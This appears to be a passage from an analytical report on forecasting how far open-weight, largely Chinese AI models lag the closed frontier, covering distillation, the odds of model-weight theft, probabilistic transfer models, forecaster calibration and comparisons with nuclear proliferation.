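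By October 2025 the average lag on Epoch AI's general index had fallen to three months, but Llama 4 had disappointed and DeepSeek had done much of the catching up. American analysts made a similar mistake in 1963, when they forecast the date of China's first nuclear bomb fairly well but expected the wrong material.

### What people expected before R1

In early 2024 some well-placed people thought Chinese AI developers were far behind American ones. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April that they were possibly two years behind the top American models. In May Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, put the American lead at two or three years.

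DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. If Tsai was right that Chinese developers were two years behind, they then covered about 29 months of American progress in nine and a half months. It seems likelier that the gap had been smaller than he thought.

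Even a good measurement from December 2024 would have been a poor guide to January 2025. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks before R1, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows V3 level with Claude 3 Opus and 9.8 months behind, the widest gap on its chart. The figures for V3 and R1 come from different indexes, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. But DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further to reason, and a forecaster who extended the trend in ordinary models had no reason to expect such a gain.

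The one good warning sign was a preview of R1, which DeepSeek put online in November 2024, two months before the full release. Anyone who tried it could see that a Chinese developer already had a working reasoning model.

### Forecasts since R1

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, a detailed story about a fictional American developer called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the story, DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's in mid-2026, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased OpenBrain model.

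The scenario's background to the theft has held up fairly well. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 went to China. The theft isn't due until February 2027. Because the scenario gives no probability, if that month passes without a theft, readers still won't know whether its authors overestimated the chance of one or simply picked the wrong month.

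Dborin's post *Prediction* was much more exact, forecasting in its full title that a frontier open-source model would come out on 3 December 2026. Dborin measured the gap between open and closed models as Raschka does, by the time since the best closed model was at the level of the best open one. Raschka happened to publish on that day and found the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. It scored 337 on an index where the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

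A shrinking gap is tempting to extend to zero. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The length of task doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months, in which time closed models make 0.8 of a doubling, so they can do tasks 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). If both rates continued, the open models would close the gap in:

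0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

That would be around the summer of 2027. But the fitted doubling times for the two groups of models are uncertain, and a small change in either would move the date by many months. There is also reason to expect the curves to bend, because copying published methods or a rival's outputs gets easier as the gap grows and stops helping once a developer has caught up.

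Anthropic made a vaguer forecast in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company expected this ability to spread to many other models eventually, and that it has now reached GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates that model to August, four months after Mythos Preview. The forecast was right about the direction, but "eventually" was too vague to test its timing.

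| Forecast | What happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, Cottier: 70% that leading developers publish less | They did | Correct |
| 2022, Cottier: 65% that Google opens fewer of its best models | Gemini stayed closed | Correct |
| 2024, Tsai: China possibly two years behind | R1 about four months behind in January 2025 | Probably much too long |
| 2024, Epoch AI: the gap will close rapidly | 12 months to about 3 within a year | Correct |
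| 2024, TIME: Llama 4 could shrink the gap | DeepSeek shrank it | Wrong developer |
| 2025, AI 2027: China about six months behind in mid-2026 | Open models about four months behind | Close |
| 2025, AI 2027: weights stolen in February 2027 | Not yet due | None |
| Dborin: a frontier open model on 3 December 2026 | The best was 93 days behind | Wrong |
| 2026, Anthropic: cyber ability will spread eventually | GLM-5.3 within about four months | Correct, but undated |

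It is too early to judge newer forecasts. For example, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive automated work. It also describes one technical area where closed laboratories could dominate, perhaps by training directly on user feedback.

### Why the measured lag runs from three months to seven

Raschka's three months and the six to seven months in Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, are both recent and both describe the best open-weight model. They differ partly in subject. Raschka uses a general index and Barry one for cybersecurity, on which Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. The UK's AI Security Institute measured cyber ability as well, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

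| Measured by | When | What the tests cover | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | November 2024 | Several benchmarks | About 12 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | 7 |
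| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 |

The lag also depends on when it is measured, since it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Barry's figure dates from mid-October, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out, so that model was only four to five months behind at release. This fits AISI's range, which is based on comparing release dates. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the cyber gap has been narrowing too.

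The measured lag also depends on which closed model one counts from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind GPT-5, which it narrowly beat, or five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, which it did not quite match. Raschka counts from the first closed model that equalled or beat the open one, which gives the shorter lag. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes its central estimate of 158 for GPT-5.5, released three days later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some cyber scores rest on only a few tests.

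Two reasonable estimates of how far Meta's Llama 3.1 lagged behind closed models differ widely. Epoch AI said in 2024 that open models had taken 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind at release. Epoch AI measured the time taken to match one particular model, while Raschka looked for the first closed model with the same overall score. Raschka's chart starts in May 2024, and the matching closed model dates from 13 May, 71 days before Llama 3.1's release. If an older closed model had already reached that score, the true lag was longer.

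Developers can also tune a model to tests that anyone can download. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Old tests become too easy over time, so SemiAnalysis sets the best score of each era to 100. On that scale, DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. GPT-4o was then seven months old, so V3's lag by this measure is almost three months shorter than its 9.8 months on the other index.

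The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how a new open model will perform on unfamiliar work. As Raschka points out, none of these measures covers models that a laboratory has built but not released. If the leader keeps a model to itself for three months, a rival that looks three months behind is actually six months behind.

### What narrowed the gap?

In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, an American official familiar with talks held in Chengdu in July 2026 said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

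Both descriptions could be true of the same developer. Suppose that distillation and better methods reinforce each other like this:

| | No distillation | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 12 months behind | 9 months behind |
| Better methods | 10 months behind | 4 months behind |

The lag falls by eight months in all. Distillation accounts for three of those months if the developer starts distilling before it improves its methods, and for six if it improves its methods first. The six-month figure is the relevant one for forecasting the effect of a crackdown, because it measures how much the lag would grow if distillation stopped tomorrow, while the three-month figure measures only what distillation contributed at the start.

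A proper test of how much the outputs of American models help would train the same model twice at the same cost, once with those outputs and once without. DeepSeek came close to the second run when it trained one version of R1 by trial and error alone, without example answers. That version's score on the mathematics contest AIME 2024 rose from 16 to 71 percent. American outputs cannot directly explain that gain, but the model started from V3, which had learned from web text that may have included answers from American models.

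In November 2024, within three months of o1's preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University were copying its reasoning. They selected about 5,000 of its answers and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Published methods clearly help too. In his GPT-3 study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that disclosing all of a model's training settings saves a follower about 8 percent of the computing cost of replicating it. He also estimated that the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer group, by about two months and Meta by only two weeks. These are one researcher's rough estimates for models from 2020 to 2022. If they are roughly right, well-staffed companies gain rather little from any single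 disclosure of this kind, though a new idea, such as training models to reason, may help far more than code or settings.

Falling training costs could also let followers catch up without copying. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes an access effect, in which more developers can afford to reach a given level, and a performance effect, in which the leaders use the same savings to build something better. Cheaper training therefore explains why followers reach last year's level, but it doesn't by itself explain why they reach it sooner than they used to.

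However, the United States has had 72 percent of new AI computing power since 2022, seven times China's share, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Something must be making up for China's smaller share, and distillation is a reasonable candidate. But having plenty of chips does not guarantee a model near the front. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Skill at training, or how much a company wants to compete in open models, must account for some of the difference.

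If distillation were the main cause of catch-up, Chinese models should be weakest in subjects where their developers cannot query the best American models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of computer systems, so rivals had little chance to collect its answers. GLM-5.3 still scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index four months later, against 165 for Mythos Preview. This is only weak evidence against distillation as the main cause, because OpenAI had put GPT-5.5, which scored 162, on general sale in April.

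This evidence suggests that distillation contributes to catch-up, but it remains unproved that distillation is the main contributor. The best test may come if American firms shut out most distillers. The official was right if the lag on private benchmarks then grows by several months, and the engineers were right if it barely changes. The new limits on chip sales to China that Washington announced in November 2026 would make the result harder to interpret.

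### What zero confirmed thefts allow

By early December 2026, no laboratory or government had publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen the complete weights of a leading laboratory's best model. The Meta and Mistral leaks involved weaker models, and the intruder at OpenAI did not reach the company's models.

A record with no thefts still allows a fairly high risk. Take five leading laboratories over the four years from 2023 to 2026, which makes 20 laboratory-years. If the hazard rate of theft is h a year for each laboratory, the chance of seeing none is e^(−20h). The 95 percent upper bound is the value of h at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

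h = ln(20) / 20 ≈ 0.15

The record rules out, at 95 percent confidence, a theft rate above about 15 percent a year for each laboratory. This bound comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by 20 laboratory-years. At a rate of 15 percent, the chance of a theft from at least one of the five laboratories in a given year would be 53 percent. The record is also consistent with a risk of nearly zero.

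The calculation assumes that every theft becomes public, which is clearly too optimistic. A victim may not notice a theft or may keep it secret. If only some thefts become public, the 20 years without a known theft are weaker evidence that thefts are rare.

| Share of thefts that become public | Upper bound on thefts per laboratory-year | Chance of at least one theft at a laboratory in a year |
|---|---|---|
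| All | 0.15 | 14% |
| Half | 0.30 | 26% |
| One in five | 0.75 | 53% |
| One in ten | 1.5 | 78% |

If a careful spy service has only a one in ten chance of being publicly exposed, a forecaster can infer almost nothing about spy services from the lack of confirmed cases. A forecaster can infer more about criminals, because they usually want to sell what they steal or demand a ransom for it.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a theft. Including the LLaMA leak gives one case in 20 laboratory-years, which raises the simple average to 5 percent a year and the upper bound to about 24 percent. Pooling the years also assumes the risk was the same in 2023 and 2026, although the weights have become far more valuable and the laboratories have tightened their security. With five laboratories, it would take another eight years without a theft to bring the upper bound down to 5 percent, even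 if every theft became public.

Forecasting platforms' questions about weight theft have the same weakness, because organisers can settle them only with public evidence. Suppose the true chance of a theft in the coming year is 10 percent and three in ten thefts come to light by the deadline. A calibrated crowd should then answer 3 percent. Anyone who reads that as the chance of a theft will underestimate the risk by a factor of about three. If the question closes with a "no", the crowd will look right whether or not anyone has taken the weights.

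## How should a forecast allow for a transfer that may never happen?

A forecast can include a possible transfer as a second route to the capability, alongside the recipient's own work, and count whichever succeeds first. Suppose the recipient's own work will take six years, a transfer has a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, and the recipient needs one year to put the transferred technology to use. The recipient then has about an 18 percent chance of having the capability by year three, while a forecast based only on its own work gives zero.

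### Two routes to the same capability

Let h be the hazard rate, d the delay between a transfer and its use, and T the time that the recipient's own work takes. For any time t between d and T:

chance by year t = 1 − e^(−h(t − d))

A transfer can help by year three only if it comes in the first two years, so the chance that the recipient has the capability by then is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 2), or 18 percent. The chance rises to 39 percent just before year six, then to 100 percent at year six, when the recipient finishes its own work.

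In the other 61 percent of cases, no transfer comes early enough to help. The median therefore stays at six years, exactly where it would be if nobody could ever help. The mean does fall:

mean = d + (1 − e^(−h(T − d))) / h = 1 + 0.393 / 0.1 ≈ 4.9 years

An official who asks only for the most probable date will hear "year six" in both cases.

| Hazard per year | Delay in years | Chance by year 3 | Chance before year 6 | Median | Mean |
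|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 4% | 10% | 6 | 5.8 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 10% | 22% | 6 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 26% | 45% | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 18% | 39% | 6 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0% | 26% | 6 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 33% | 63% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0% | 45% | 6 | 5.3 |

With a one-year delay, the median date doesn't move until the hazard passes about 0.14 a year. At 0.2, year six is still the single most likely date, although the recipient will probably have the capability sooner. The delay matters as much as the hazard for near-term risk, since a three-year delay removes all risk before year three.

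A hazard of 0.1 a year is high for an average country. Kroenig's count of twelve recipients works out to 0.001 to 0.002 a year, and at 0.002 the chance of a transfer by year three is only 0.4 percent. The 0.1 figure suits a country that is looking for help and has found a supplier with a reason to give it.

The forecaster usually doesn't know the hazard, which is the yearly chance of a transfer. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, which averages 0.1. Three years without a transfer make the lower figure more plausible, and the average falls to 0.08. But the forecaster should lower the estimate this far only if a transfer would certainly have been detected.

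The model assumes that the recipient's own work takes a fixed time, which it seldom does. If the recipient has a 10 percent chance of finishing alone by year three, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.82, or 26 percent, assuming the two routes are independent. But a determined government is more likely to succeed by both routes, so the successes would overlap and 26 percent would be somewhat too high. Because the model always takes the earlier of the two dates, it also cannot represent help that slows a recipient down, as Montgomery thinks Khan's stolen plans may have done.

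### Ways of writing the forecast

A range of dates with probabilities is more informative than the earliest and most probable dates alone, which for the invented recipient are year one and year six whether the hazard is 0.02 or 0.2. At a hazard of 0.1, the recipient has a 10 percent chance of having the capability by about year two, a 25 percent chance by just before year four, and a 61 percent chance of needing the full six years. At 0.02, the chance reaches 10 percent only just before year six.

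A forecaster can also ask conditional questions, such as "If someone copies the weights by June, will this developer match the model by December?" Suppose the chance of a match is 80 percent if the weights are copied and 15 percent if they are not, and the chance of copying is 10 percent. The overall chance of a match is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 22 percent. Separating the estimates can show two people that they agree on the 80 percent but disagree about the risk of theft. The Rumsfeld Commission's five-year rule was only one part of such a forecast.

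Conditional forecasts are slow to score. If each condition has a 10 percent chance, only about five of 50 questions will let organisers check what the forecaster predicted would follow a theft. If a theft stays secret, organisers will score the forecast under the wrong condition. The theft also doesn't explain the whole gap between 80 and 15 percent, because a developer able to steal weights may have a powerful government behind it that would help it in other ways.

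Forecasting a transfer, its detection and its effect separately avoids some of this. In the invented figures below, outsiders notice four transfers in ten and can then disrupt the recipient's work, so a transfer saves the recipient less time if it is noticed.

| What happens this year | Chance | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 90% | None |
| A transfer that outsiders notice | 4% | 1 year |
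| A transfer that nobody notices | 6% | 4 years |

The average saving is 0.28 years, or a little over three months, which matches none of the three outcomes, so a planner would do better with the whole table. The planner can also use it to update the forecast. If nobody reports a transfer during the year, the chance that one has happened falls only from 10 percent to 6 percent (6 / 96). Each part of the forecast can also go to the people best placed to judge it: specialists on the supplier for the transfer, counter-intelligence officers for detection, and engineers for the effect.

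### The base rate of large jumps

A forecaster with no evidence about a particular supplier might start from how often technologies jump in general. AI Impacts looked for jumps in 21 areas, from ship sizes to superconductors. It called a jump large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the researchers judged it a clear departure from the trend.

| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
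|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

A trend had on average 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which gives a 0.6 percent chance of one in six years. That is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers searched for trends with jumps. The two AI trends they examined, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, a neural network that won a 2012 image recognition contest by a wide margin, did not count as a jump, but the researchers had only two earlier years to compare it with.

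The counts depend heavily on which curve a researcher fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

These figures count new world records, so they are more useful for checking the assumed effect of a transfer than for estimating how likely one is in a given year. Grace explains the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, as the crossing of a threshold. Planes had been getting faster and flying farther for years, but their speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. A transfer could have a similarly abrupt effect if it supplies the one missing part, so a forecaster should ask what the recipient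 still lacks before estimating the jump in capability.

### How good are people at giving the numbers?

All of these methods need sensible probabilities, and officials tend to be far too sure of their judgements. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgements. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering "50 percent" to everything. They were even more overconfident about forecasts than about current facts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

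Some officials first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who had not (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but they would have scored better still by always answering 50 percent.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they saw. Friedman showed some of them a claim and others its opposite. The average probabilities for the two should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110. Asking only "Has Russia given North Korea a submarine reactor?" may therefore produce too high an estimate. Friedman recommends weighing several possibilities together. Here, those would include that North Korea built the reactor itself and that the submarine has no working reactor yet.

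These were quick survey answers, and formal intelligence work can turn out differently. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, in which the analysts were not confident enough. Friedman's advice to treat an unlikely statement as closer to 40 percent than 10 percent would also be a mistake for rare events, because half of the statements in the paired questions were true by design. Someone who raised the yearly chance of a transfer from 2 percent to 40 percent would be predicting one every two or three years.

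*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, tests how much accuracy is lost by using vague words, which might seem safer than exact numbers if people are this overconfident. It uses 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into bands, moved each forecast to the middle of its band, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. Seven bands correspond to a set of phrases such as "very unlikely", three to low, medium and high confidence, and two to "we judge that it will" or "will not".

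| Forecasters | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15% worse |
| Everyone | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31% worse |
| Superforecasters, the top 2 percent | 40% worse | 236% worse | 562% worse |

A few questions inflate the superforecasters' average losses from rounding. Their median losses were 10, 55 and 142 percent. Rounding still hurt the best forecasters most, and it did not help the untrained ones.

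Rounding is particularly harmful for transfers because their probabilities are small. The lowest of seven equal bands runs from 0 to 14 percent, so chances of 2 percent and 12.5 percent both round to 7 percent. A warning sign that multiplied the odds by seven could therefore leave the forecast unchanged. The scale that US intelligence adopted in 2015 avoids this by ending its lowest band at 5 percent, and rounding to it made the average forecast only 0.7 percent worse. But people made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the study is no evidence that anyone can tell a hazard of 0.05 a year from one of 0.1 over six years.

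### Errors about the recipient's own work

The estimate of progress without a transfer can also be badly wrong, and in AI such estimates have often been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and Todd. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

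Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and that nobody knew in early 2025 whether this would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued.

"Almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right, though the same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July 2026. Both helped write the scenario, so their assessment is fairly candid.

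In the two-route example, an error in estimating how long the recipient's own work will take can affect the forecast more than the possibility of a transfer. The recipient has a 26 percent chance of having the capability by year four. Doubling the hazard of transfer raises that to 45 percent, but if the recipient's own work takes four years instead of six, the chance is 100 percent.

### How long do old cases stay informative?

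Most known transfers come from nuclear history, but many are more than 40 years old. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, Kaplow (2024) used a rolling window to test whether the causes of proliferation have stayed the same. He built a statistical model on one span of years, checked how well it predicted other periods, then moved the span forward and repeated the test. If the causes had never changed, a model built on the 1950s should predict the 1990s about as well as one built on the 1980s. Kaplow found that the causes have shifted. Nuclear technology has become easier to get, rivalries have changed, and there is now a treaty against the spread of the bomb.

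That is a reason to give old cases less weight, though how much less is unclear. Of Kroenig's twelve recipients, the two that first got help before 1970 both built a bomb, as did two of the ten that first got it later. The success rate is 33 percent if all twelve count equally, 27 percent if the two early cases count half, and 20 percent if they are left out. With so few cases, the range of possible rates is far wider than the differences between these figures.

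How long past countries took to get from foreign help to a first weapon may also matter less now. Kaplow suggests, partly from Iran's example, that a country wanting the bomb is now more likely to acquire everything just short of one than to build one in secret. Such a country might never build a weapon, but foreign help might soon bring it within a few months of one.

AI cases probably become outdated even faster, since security and the value of model weights have changed a great deal since Meta's LLaMA leak in 2023. Without confirmed thefts of frontier weights, nobody can test this with a rolling window.

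### Bombs and weights

The two-route model can describe the theft of an AI model as well as a nuclear transfer, but most of the numbers change. The main difference is that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights (*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, 2025).

| | Nuclear weapons | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Own work | Years or decades | Months, for a developer close behind the frontier |
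| Delay after a transfer | Six years or more from first help, in Kroenig's successful cases | Days or weeks, with enough chips |
| What the recipient must already have | Plants, fissile material and skilled staff, unless the supplier provides them | Chips and people who can run a model |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | Almost free |
| How long the gain lasts | Decades | Until the recipient's own models catch up |
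| Who can see the signs | Often outsiders, from purchases and buildings | Mostly the supplier |

If a developer is seven months behind the best model and could run a stolen copy after one month, a theft would help it catch up sooner only if it happened within six months. At a hazard of 0.1 a year, the chance of that is 5 percent. At 0.5 a year, which fits the public record only if most thefts stay secret, it is 22 percent. If finding enough chips lengthens the one-month delay to five, the theft has to happen within two months, and the 22 percent falls to 8 percent. A shortage of chips can therefore limit the benefit of a theft, though less than a lack of plants and fissile material limits the benefit of a stolen bomb design. These figures are for one model, and each new frontier model gives the thief another opportunity. At a hazard of 0.5 a year, the chance of at least one theft within a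 year is 39 percent.

As with nuclear weapons, the developer's own research gives little warning of a theft or leak, so a forecaster has to study the supplier too. Forecasters also have to watch more than one route. American analysts watched China's plutonium reactor while China was making its first bomb from uranium, and someone who watches only for stolen model weights could similarly miss distillation or the hiring of experienced staff. The recipient's skill matters less than it did in Libya's nuclear program, because running a model takes little tacit knowledge, but it matters again when the recipient tries to train a successor.

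A forecaster should not assume that AI transfers will involve the long delays seen in nuclear cases. Libya's failure to use its centrifuges after six years is weak evidence that a developer that already has the chips would also be slow. The nuclear hazard rate, meaning the chance that a transfer happens in a given period if it has not happened already, does not apply to AI either. States seldom hand over a reprocessing plant by accident, while one person with access can post a model's weights for everyone.

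People who compare AI with nuclear technology disagree about which parts match. NPSGlobal's *The Blind Spot in AI Governance* calls model weights the "fissile core" of AI. Much does depend on protecting the weights, but unlike fissile material, they are no longer scarce once somebody has copied them. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists instead likens AI chips to the means of enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. This comparison is closer, because chips are physical and a few countries control most of the supply. The article finds little other similarity, because civil and military AI are not sharply distinct in the way that civil and military nuclear programmes are.

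AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison more broadly, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the nuclear example encourages false hopes of controlling who gets a model. It criticises, among others, Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has called for an international AI agency on the scale of the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use the comparison, is more favourable. It accepts that software is intangible, that AI moves faster and that private companies lead it, but finds that the analogy can still help identify mistakes to avoid.

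The objection from AI Frontiers is about policy, and a forecaster can accept it and still use the two-route model. If controls on AI models are likely to fail, the forecaster should assign a higher hazard to a transfer.
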